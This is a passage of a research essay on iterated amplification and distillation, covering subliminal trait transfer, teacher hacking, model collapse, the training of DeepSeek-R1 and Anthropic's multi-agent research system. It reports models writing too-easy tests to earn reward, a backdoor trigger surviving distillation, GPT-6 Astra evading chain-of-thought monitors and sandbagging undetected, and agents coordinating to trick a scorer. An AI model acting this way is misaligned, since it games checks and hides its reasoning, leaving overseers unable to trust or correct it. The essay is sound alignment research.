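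LADDER uses the easier integrals as exercises. They aren't parts of the hard one, and their answers aren't combined to solve it. Like iterated amplification, LADDER moves from easy questions to hard ones, but it replaces H's judgment with a numerical check. An error at one level can't become the standard for the next, because the program would reject it.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 theorem prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek, follows the original loop more closely. A large general model splits a theorem into smaller statements, and a small prover tries to prove each one in the proof checker Lean. When it has proved them all, the developers combine the pieces into one complete proof, add the large model's explanation of how it split the theorem, and train a new prover on the result. They then train the new prover with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepts.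 The final model proved 88.9% of the theorems in miniF2F, a standard test set drawn largely from school mathematics competitions. It writes whole proofs itself, so the benefit of splitting did survive training here. But it is hard to tell from the final result how much of the score comes from copying the assembled proofs and how much from reinforcement learning.

### Who judged, and for how many rounds

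Set side by side, the experiments differ most in who supplied the standard for a good answer.

| Experiment | Who split the task | What decided that an answer was good | Did a model learn to answer without the split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay puzzles | The players | The puzzle's solution | No model trained |
| Film reviews (Ought) | Experts | Judges who saw one step each | No model trained |
| Five algorithmic tasks (Christiano and colleagues) | A script | The script | Yes |
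| Book summaries | A fixed procedure | People comparing summaries | No |
| Recursive language models | A larger model | Known answers | No |
| LADDER | The model, into easier versions | A numerical check | Yes |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | A larger model | Lean | Yes |

In the experiments where a student model learned to answer without splitting the task, a script or program determined which answers were correct. These tasks also split most cleanly, because an exact rule determines whether the parts add up to the whole. For example, a proof can be split into lemmas, and 50 shuffles into two sets of 25. The point of a novel or a reader's impression of a film review depends on how distant parts of the text relate to each other, and both people and models missed some of these connections when the text was split up.

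This pattern partly reflects which tasks researchers choose, since mechanical checks make training easier and success easier to measure. It therefore supports Wentworth less strongly than a sceptic might think. The book summaries also show that a model can learn something useful from a task that splits imperfectly, which is all that a single round of amplification requires.

The evidence on repeated rounds is weaker. The shuffling task stacked five levels of learned answers, but a script was in charge instead of a person. The recursive language model learned from a single batch of transcripts. The book summariser built higher-level summaries from lower-level ones, and people judged them throughout, but no generation learned to do a whole tree's work in one call and then served as the helper for the next. None of these experiments combined real human judgment with several full generations,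 so none measured whether a model stays tied to human judgment after repeated distillation.

Collecting the human demonstrations for a small version of that experiment would have been feasible. At ten minutes each, the 24,000 demonstrations that the shortest-path task required would have taken 4,000 hours, or about six months at the 150 hours a week that Ought's participants were working between them in 2019. However, Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations. The experiment would also need a task that people split up using judgment and whose answers someone can still check. The film reviews met that condition, since an expert who had read the whole text could say whether the judges were right, but no student model was trained on the judges' answers in Ought's trial.

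## Experiments on what a distilled model inherits and loses

Researchers have also studied the distillation step by itself in some detail. In almost all of these studies the teacher is a language model. None uses a person working with many copies of a language model as the teacher, so any lesson for amplified humans is an extrapolation.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed the teacher to love a certain animal and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers. The student started as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction. They trained it on the remaining replies and then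 asked it for its favourite animal.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 10,000 replies per teacher. One of their models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, mentioned wolves in about 9% of its answers before training and about 50% after training on numbers written by a teacher with a preference for wolves. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or chains of reasoning, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour. Filtering can't easily prevent it, because nothing in a list of numbers looks objectionable.

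The effect normally requires teacher and student to share a starting model, and Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose a model has only two parameters, u and v, which both start at 0, and u + v measures its preference for owls. One training step to increase that preference moves the teacher to u = v = 0.1. The model's answer to an unrelated question is 2u − v, so the teacher now answers 0.1 where the original answered 0. A student that starts from the original and learns this answer by gradient descent (always moving in the direction that improves the match fastest) ends up at u = 0.04 and v = −0.02. Its u + v is now 0.02, a tenth of the teacher's, even though it was never trained on owls.

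In general, let Δ be the teacher's small change in parameters, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's answers respond to its parameters. The teacher's answers then differ from the original's by about JΔ. If the student minimises squared error, its first step goes in the direction JᵀJΔ, and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or sideways, whatever questions the developers use. If the two start from different models, the expression is no longer a square, so the overlap can be negative.

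The theorem covers a single small training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines longer training in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns the digits, while the student learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise. The student still classifies 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

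On 78% of training steps, copying pushed the student very slightly towards reading digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed that push, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the three outputs just as well as before. The imitation loss therefore didn't indicate whether the hidden ability had transferred. They also penalized the student's KL divergence from the original model, relaxing the penalty as training went on, but accuracy still reached 49%.

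What the student inherits also depends on how far the teacher has moved from their shared starting point. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, trained teachers on the same task with increasingly large steps. At a large enough step size, the teacher still classified 94.8% of digits correctly, but its student learned nothing about them. Averaging several teachers with different starting points also eliminated the effect.

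*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for language models. Instructing a model to love cats has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to its internal activations, and the student learns to add a similar vector. The vector also shifts which numbers the model chooses, in ways specific to that model, so a student learns the vector poorly from numbers generated by a different model.

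The same researchers found no effect in any of three models when training could change all the weights. It appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. Nief and colleagues also saw it disappear under full training, and found it sensitive to wording. The wolf student's rate fell from 50% to 13% when they removed the standard opening instruction it had seen in training. They call the effect fragile, which is fair for the open models they tested. However, Cloud and colleagues found it consistently in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the methods its training service uses. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered many subjects.

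A student can inherit a teacher's focus on a subject without inheriting its attitude towards that subject. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, compared teachers instructed to love cats with teachers instructed to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-lovers named a cat 42% of the time and students of the cat-haters 39%, against 8% for the original model. Attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which the lovers' students named as their favourite in 65% of answers and the haters' students in only 3%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also pick up traits similar to the teacher's, for example among 30 colours. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that transfer in models that process images grew stronger with more of the teacher's data.

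Iterated amplification would probably meet the main condition, because developers would want to build each student from the same base model as the helpers. If a person wrote every final answer in her own words, this would presumably block much of the transfer, since she shares no parameters with the student. But in the version that Christiano and colleagues built, a model that imitates the person writes most of the training data.

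Asking a model to reword the helpers' text isn't a safe substitute either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model that loved a particular animal paraphrase ordinary texts faithfully. Training on the paraphrases raised students' preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and students picked up the preference even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Starting each student from a different base model might be a better precaution, though it would make distillation more expensive.

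### Learning the teacher's faults

A teacher model is usually an imperfect substitute for the real target, such as good human answers, so a student can get closer to the teacher by learning its faults. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens, using three models from Google's T5 family. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, was the "oracle", and its output was defined as correct. A teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million first learned from the oracle's summaries of 25,000 texts. The student then learned from the teacher on 200,000 texts. Because the oracle was a model, the researchers could measure how far the student was from it as well as from the teacher.

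Tiapkin and colleagues first gave the student one fixed summary per text and trained it on the collection 50 times. On texts outside the training set, the student kept getting closer to the teacher. It also got closer to the oracle at first, but then began to move away. They call this teacher hacking, by analogy with models that exploit errors in a reward. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would have stopped matching the teacher on new texts.

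The problem didn't occur when the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for every pass, or when training stopped after one to three passes. When the student wrote new text for 10% of the training batches, its distance from the oracle levelled off instead of growing, and at 50% the problem disappeared. For a fixed number of summaries, using many different texts worked better than summarizing fewer texts several times each, although variety made almost no difference in a translation task.

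In iterated amplification, the closest counterpart to this teacher is the model that imitates how the person splits questions and combines replies, and the person herself corresponds to the oracle. Developers can easily generate new answers from that model, so they can probably avoid teacher hacking. But those answers contain no new information about the person, so if the model misrepresents her on some kind of question, generating more of them won't correct the error.

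Some of the faults may come from outcome-based training before distillation. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students had answered correctly by majority vote before distillation but got wrong afterwards. The students had often inherited overconfidence from teachers that had learned to exploit rewards for correct answers. In many cases at least one of a student's 16 attempts was still right, but the correct answer no longer won the vote. A developer could truthfully say that such a student learned only by imitation, even though it shows the effects of its teacher's reinforcement learning.

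### Training on the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation, which is closely related to DAgger, trains a language model on its own attempts. A teacher model corrects each attempt by giving its own next-token probabilities at every position.

In *On-Policy Distillation*, Kevin Lu (2025) of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported that a student model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 400,000 examples, solved 60% of the problems in a mathematics competition for high-school students. After about 150 steps of on-policy distillation, it solved 70%. Lu also used an earlier version of a model as the teacher to restore the model's ability to follow instructions, which it had partly lost when trained on a company's documents.

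Work from 2026 has found several conditions under which the method fails, and the most relevant is a teacher that is too strong. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters under several teachers, and the student failed to learn from the most capable one. Christiano anticipated this difficulty when he proposed teaching only what the student can reproduce. With weaker teachers, the student progressed quickly but soon stopped improving because it had little more to learn from them. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes runs in which the loss stopped falling while student and teacher still differed substantially.

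A teacher may also fail to correct mistakes. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) trained an already capable student only on problems it was getting wrong. The student's divergence from the teacher fell during training, but so did its accuracy on new problems. This is probably because the teacher had to predict the next token after a wrong step, and a plausible continuation of a wrong argument is often more of the same argument. The result weakens the hope that a teacher shown a false seventh step will teach the student to say that it is false. An amplified human might do better than these teachers because she could stop and object if she noticed the mistake.

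The method also seems better at passing on procedures than facts. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a student had to look up numbers in memorised tables, using each result in the next lookup. A student trained with the mode-seeking form of KL divergence followed the procedure perfectly but got most of the numbers wrong, for example giving 0135 instead of 8135. A student trained with the mass-covering form recalled the numbers. A plausible explanation is that a student rarely writes a fact it doesn't know, so the teacher has few chances to reinforce it. A late-generation team would have to pass on both facts and procedures, so developers would probably need both kinds of training.

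A teacher model that can't solve a problem may still provide useful guidance on parts of it. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) gives more weight to stored attempts that the student seems able to learn from, which improved results in mathematics and programming by up to 2.7 percentage points.

### Copies of copies

Experiments on model collapse, in which each model trains on text from the previous one, come closest to repeated distillation. In the best-known example, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval buildings with a list of jackrabbits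 with tails of different colours.

Rare things disappear first, because a finite sample often leaves them out and the next model then isn't trained on them. For example, if one fits a bell curve to 100 random points by maximum likelihood, draws 100 new points from the fitted curve and repeats this, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round. After 100 rounds, about 37% of it is left. In iterated amplification, the rare things might include a person's doubts or her unusual objections.

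Collapse is avoidable if the original data remain. Shumailov and colleagues saw only minor degradation when they kept 10% of the human text in every generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to them. In a simple regression model, they proved that replacement makes the error after n rounds n times as large as after one. If all data accumulate, the factor is at most

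1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

so ten rounds multiply the error by 10 in one case and by about 1.55 in the other. Small language models also stayed stable when their training data accumulated.

Later results complicate this. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Joshua Kazdan and colleagues (2025) kept all the data but trained each model on only a fixed-size sample of it. Performance declined slowly instead of collapsing. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) define collapse more strictly, as the point where adding data stops helping. In their analysis, this can happen when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic.

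None of this gives a figure for how much fresh human judgment each generation would need, but the earlier calculation of how errors grow over the generations shows what the answer depends on. If a fraction f of each generation's examples comes directly from people and the rest repeat the previous model's errors, g in that calculation is 1 − f, and the share of bad answers levels off at

d / f

where d is the share of errors that copying adds in each round. If d is 2% and a tenth of the examples come from people, the share settles at 20%. With no examples from people, it keeps growing until nearly every answer is bad.

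Old human data would help less here than in the collapse experiments, where the target never changes. In each round of amplification, the student has to give answers that earlier teams couldn't. Developers can keep using old records of how people split questions, but those records don't show what people would say about a new kind of question. The fraction f would therefore have to include new judgments about the hardest questions in each generation, which are the most expensive to collect and the hardest to check. But no one in the collapse experiments works with each model and rejects its bad output. If the amplified overseer can do this reliably, fewer new examples might be enough.

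### Students that outperform their source

Copying can also remove errors. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained models on the moves of human chess players. A model trained on players rated no higher than 1000 played at about 1500, as did one trained on players rated up to 1300, but a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not clearly surpass those players.

The improvement depended on how the researchers used the model's probabilities. Suppose that in some position the players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six worse moves 10% of the time. An exact imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time. If the researchers square every probability and rescale them to add up to one, it finds the best move

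0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01) ≈ 73%

of the time. This works like a majority vote among the players, so it can't remove mistakes that most of them share. It also means that the model outplays the players by no longer copying their behaviour exactly, although every move it favours is one that they often make.

Natalie Abreu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two further ways a student can surpass the experts it learns from in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. It can follow whichever expert is best in a given area, or combine what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could. These two ways would matter more for iterated amplification, because the copies in HCH may share most of their mistakes.

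OpenAI researchers studied a related case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability and measured how much of the difference between the two it recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student would score 90% with correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half. When training also rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers, it recovered nearly 80%. It did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, even though that was the tested task closest to reproducing human judgment.

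The students partly copied and partly corrected their supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might be better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating GPT-2's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that students gain more when their knowledge differs from their supervisor's, and that models make increasingly similar mistakes as they become more capable. Helpers and students built from the same base model would then be poor at correcting one another's mistakes.

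Correction can help or harm anchoring. A student that overrides a person's arithmetic probably gives an answer closer to what she would say on reflection, but one that overrides her view of which risks are acceptable has replaced her judgment with its own. The imitation loss penalises both departures in the same way, and a reward for confidence encourages both.

### Approving steps without rewarding their results

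Approval-based amplification needs some way to use an overseer's ratings without teaching the student to manipulate later events. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, each action earns only

immediate reward + approval

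where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can look far ahead, but if the action later produces a high reward in a way the overseer didn't foresee, the agent gets no extra credit for it.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded it when the program passed the tests, so it learned to write tests that were too easy. MONA removed that incentive because the credit for writing tests didn't depend on whether the later program passed them.

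Of the methods discussed here, MONA comes closest to an experimental version of the myopia that Hubinger wanted from an imitator. But its myopia applies only to what training rewards, so a learned optimiser inside the model might still plan ahead in pursuit of its own objective. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA replaces multi-step exploits with single-step ones, which they consider easier to deal with. A single persuasive but misleading answer can still win approval. Training also doesn't reward the agent for a good strategy that the overseer can't recognise as good, so the overseer's foresight limits what the agent can learn. That limit would rise with each generation only if amplification improved the overseer's foresight.

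### Copying a model that developers don't trust

*AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers using distillation to remove faults, though distillation also risks passing them on or adding new ones. A capable model might have acquired bad aims during reinforcement learning, perhaps because it earned rewards by cheating. Developers would train a weaker, more trustworthy model to imitate it, using only examples in which the capable model behaves well. They can be selective because the capable model can produce as many examples as they need. If cheating caused the bad aims, a copy that never sees any cheating might learn the capable model's abilities without its bad aims.

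Redwood also suggests, more speculatively, that the copy might learn to predict a scheming agent without becoming one. It would then behave like a mixture of the agents that could have produced the examples. Outside the training examples, those agents might behave differently, and some might make mistakes that people could detect.

The plan could fail in several ways. The examples might contain sabotage too subtle to filter out. Even if every example is harmless, they might reveal enough about the original model for training to rebuild much the same internal structure. Or the bad aims might come from something other than the cheating, such as a general tendency of training to produce schemers, and copying wouldn't remove that cause.

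Subliminal learning makes the second possibility more worrying, because in Redwood's central case the abilities are copied back into the capable model's own base model, so teacher and student share a starting point. But extensive reinforcement learning may move the teacher far from that starting point. Doing so stopped subliminal learning in Chauhan and Shah's small network, though nobody knows whether the same holds for large language models. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a clean student learned from a teacher with a planted trigger for harmful behaviour. The student learned to respond to the trigger while getting better at refusing ordinary harmful requests, so it would have scored better on a standard safety test. However, the training prompts contained the trigger, so the result doesn't show what would happen if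 developers managed to exclude it.

Redwood considers such techniques mildly to moderately promising, partly because distillation takes little enough compute to repeat many times. Researchers could use the repeated runs to question the copy during training about the examples it is learning from. If those examples contain hidden sabotage, the copy may for a time understand the sabotage well enough to explain it but not yet have acquired a reason to lie.

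## What AI systems in use show about staying close to human judgment

No leading AI developer appears to train its models by pure imitative amplification. The models people use today learned partly by imitation and partly from rewards, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether a purely imitative system would stay close to human judgment. They can show what happens to a model's reasoning when training shifts from human examples to rewards, and how well a model works when it delegates parts of a task to copies of itself.

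### What rewards did to R1-Zero's reasoning

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 is old by the field's standards, but *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training in unusual detail, including the failures.

They started from a base model that had learned to predict text from web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so even the base model didn't imitate only people. They first trained it into R1-Zero using only outcome-based reinforcement learning. They left out human demonstrations because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

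R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for using the required format, and training then compared each attempt with the whole group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all 16 attempts have the right format and four are correct, the correct ones get +1.73 and the others −0.58. The model then becomes more likely to write text like the correct attempts.

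R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The reward did not penalize this, since a correct answer scored the same in any mixture of languages.

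The training penalized moving away from a reference model, but only very weakly. In the earlier notation, β was 0.001, so a reward difference of 1 could in principle multiply an answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰. The developers also replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, about 25 times in all, so the penalty applied only to drift since the last replacement. According to Lambert, several recipes from 2026 have no such penalty, so training probably now does less to keep models close to the original imitator.

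### Restoring a human style

To make R1 itself, the developers went back to the base model and alternated imitation with reinforcement learning.

| Stage | What the model learned from | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Imitation | Thousands of R1-Zero's solutions, rewritten in a human style | 59.0% |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | Rewards for correct answers, format and keeping to one language | 74.0% |
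| 3. Imitation | About 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions from the stage 2 model | 78.1% |
| 4. Reinforcement learning | The same kinds of reward, plus ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8% |

The demonstrations in stage 1 came only partly from humans. R1-Zero wrote the solutions, and the developers kept the readable ones with correct answers. People then rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

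The stage 1 model did much worse than R1-Zero on the AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples, so it isn't a fair measure of how much readability reduces performance. They tested that more directly on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, which increasingly mixed languages during training when it had no language reward. Adding a reward equal to the share of words in the right language kept the model consistent. It did about as well at mathematics as it had without the reward, and slightly worse at programming.

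The finished R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on the AIME but worse on two other tests. It solved 78.8% of the problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad, against 88.1% for R1-Zero, and answered 71.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 75.8%. R1 also had to learn writing and conversation, so its human style may not be the cause of the lower scores. But Guo and colleagues say that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors".

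A simple reward can thus keep reasoning readable with only a small loss in performance, at least in a model of this size. But readable reasoning isn't necessarily closer to human judgment. Guo and colleagues say they wanted R1 to think aloud in the first person mainly to make a better product. They attribute the lifelike style mostly to their own engineering and warn that it may lead people to trust the model too much. R1's steps look more like a person's than R1-Zero's do, but for both models, training kept the steps that led to correct answers.

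### Who set the standard for R1

People also had less say in what counted as a good answer than the word "demonstrations" suggests. About 600,000 of the examples in stage 3 were reasoning problems. Most had answers that a program could check. For some, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared R1's answer with a reference answer. For programming problems, another model wrote the programs that generated test cases, and the developers kept the tests that correct human solutions passed.

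Helpfulness has no reference answer to check replies against, so the developers had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of replies four times and averaged its judgments. They then trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs. Most of the preferences described as human in the recipe therefore came from a model. In the 2018 amplification experiments, a model also took the place of H, but it had at least learned from H's own demonstrations.

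The reward model was easy to exploit. When the developers trained against it for longer, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests, so they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in stage 4. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, adds that such rewards were feasible only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid.

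Guo and colleagues also tried two methods that are closer to iterated amplification. In one, a model rated each step of a solution. They found it hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and they couldn't keep the model being trained from exploiting the rater. In the other, which copied AlphaGo's loop, the model searched through a tree of possible continuations, and the developers trained it on the answers the search found, then repeated the process. A text can continue in far more ways than a board game, and they couldn't train a good enough model to judge unfinished solutions. They add that other teams might still make these methods work. But AlphaGo's loop inspired iterated amplification, and their version of it stalled because they lacked a reliable judge of unfinished work. Iterated amplification gives that job to a person.

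Stages 2 and 3 together do resemble one round of amplification and distillation. The stage 2 model attempted each problem several times, and the developers kept only the correct solutions. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, at least one of 16 attempts will be right with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 97%

Selecting only the model's correct attempts makes it a much better teacher than using single attempts. The base model, trained to imitate the selected solutions and some other data, scored 78.1%, compared with 74.0% for the model that wrote the solutions. This shows that a student can gain by imitating an amplified version of a model of the same size. But the amplification relied on an answer key, which people wouldn't have for the questions that matter most here.

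The developers used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller models by imitation alone. One with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6% on the AIME, while the same base model reached only 47.0% when they trained it by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps instead. Smaller imitation-trained models from the same Qwen family scored lower, with 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion and 69.7% at 14 billion.

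Imitation was therefore an economical and effective way to pass on an ability. But the six students are imitative only in the weakest sense, because the ability they copied came from outcome-based training of a much larger model. Guo and colleagues expect that going beyond human intelligence may take more of that training.

### A lead model and its helpers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that looks more like HCH. When someone asks Anthropic's model Claude to research a question, a lead agent (a model that can use tools such as web search) makes a plan and typically creates three to five subagents. Each searches for a different part of the answer. The lead agent combines their findings and can create more subagents if something is missing. A separate agent then matches the claims in the finished report to sources.

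In one test, the system had to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. It succeeded by dividing the work among subagents, while a single agent that searched step by step failed.

| | HCH | Anthropic's research system |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits the question | A person at every level | The lead agent |
| Who answers the parts | Copies of that person, who can split them again | Subagents one level down |
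| Who checks the replies | The person who asked for them | The lead agent, with another agent for citations |
| Where people come in | At every step | They ask the question, write the instructions and test the system |

The last row matters most for anchoring. Anthropic's staff studied how skilled people do research and put their strategies into the instructions, such as starting with broad searches and narrowing them later. Anyone can trace such a rule to the people who wrote it. But a subagent, not a person, decides whether one website is more reliable than another, and its model wasn't trained purely to predict what a particular person would decide.

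Early versions of the agents consistently preferred low-quality websites designed to rank highly in search results over academic papers and personal blogs. Human testers noticed, and the staff added guidance on choosing sources. Anthropic cites this fault as an example of what automated evaluation misses, although it also uses a model to grade reports on accuracy, completeness and the quality of their sources. Asking more subagents to vote would hardly have helped, because they shared the preference.

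On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. But Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while its single agents use about four times as many. In a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a single agent would have gained from using the same number of tokens as the team. The team still meets the requirement for iterated amplification, which is only that a team does better than one copy.

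It also had some of the same trouble as Ought's relay. When the lead agent gave a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The lead agent had to learn to specify a goal, a format, useful tools and clear limits for each part. Anthropic found the design a poor fit for tasks whose parts depend heavily on one another, which at the time included most programming. This supports Wentworth's view that coordination is the hard part. But copies that can follow pages of written procedure are easier to coordinate than new employees, as Shah had argued.

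Agents can also organise themselves in ways nobody intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents divided work among themselves to trick an automated scorer. But OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, so this isn't evidence about pure imitators.

The research system also implements only the amplification half of the scheme, because Anthropic improved it mainly by rewriting prompts rather than by distillation. As with the book summaries, readers can check where a claim came from, here by following a sentence's citation to its source.

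### Whether people can still read the reasoning

The reasoning that some models write out before they answer, called a chain of thought, might offer another kind of trail. Developers use other models to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. If it reliably showed how a model reached its answer, people could check for themselves whether a person might take the same steps. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers helped write a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo later reported.

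OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company calls its most capable broadly deployed model, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more technical system card on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models.

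OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less. This effect may be small, because the evasion OpenAI reports came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade.

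These are the company's own results, and they compare two finished models. They don't show whether reinforcement learning caused the decline or whether a purely imitative model would have avoided it. They do show that a model can write readable words and still leave out some of its thoughts. DeepSeek could fix mixed languages with a reward because a program can count words, but no program can measure how much a model has left out.

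An imitator wouldn't automatically be more open, because people often leave incriminating details out of what they write, and a model trained to copy them may learn to do the same. In iterated amplification, the team could try to set a better example by always writing down its real reasons, including embarrassing ones. The student would then have to copy that openness along with the answers, but the imitation loss would measure only how closely its text resembled the team's.

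### How much of the work is left to people

AI systems now also do much of the work of building their successors. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic describes a benchmark in which a model gets the data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code Claude writes has become the main constraint on speed at the company.

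The 80% is Anthropic's own figure, and it measures code rather than judgment. A person can decide what a program should do, let a model write it and still control the result. Similarly, the people in iterated amplification could let a model build all the training software as long as they kept deciding which answers were good. DeepSeek's recipe is more concerning here than Anthropic's figure because a model also made many of the decisions about quality.

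The review bottleneck will create pressure to reduce the human share of the work. Suppose that work on a new model takes 1,000 hours and that AI does 80% of it. Even if the AI's share took no time, people would still need 200 hours, so the work could go at most five times faster. This limit is Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cites. Any further speedup has to come from people doing less, and a company that insists on human judgment in every generation will look slow next to one that doesn't.

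With less human input, the system would drift from human judgment fairly quickly. Halving the share of examples that come from people doubles the level at which bad answers settle, by the earlier calculation of copied errors. Careful automated checking could lower that level, but someone would have to know that the checker was reliable.

The Decoder reports three futures that Anthropic considers. Progress might level off, or AI might come to improve itself fully. Anthropic believes it is on a path between these, where people keep control of the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the upper end, each person would oversee as much work as 1,000 people do now, which is close to the ratio in the transit example, where a living person did one of the 1,111 hours of work. But the person at the head of that tree still read the ten replies to her questions and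 wrote the answer herself. Someone who sets a direction and reviews a sample of the results makes far fewer of the judgments that a later model would copy.
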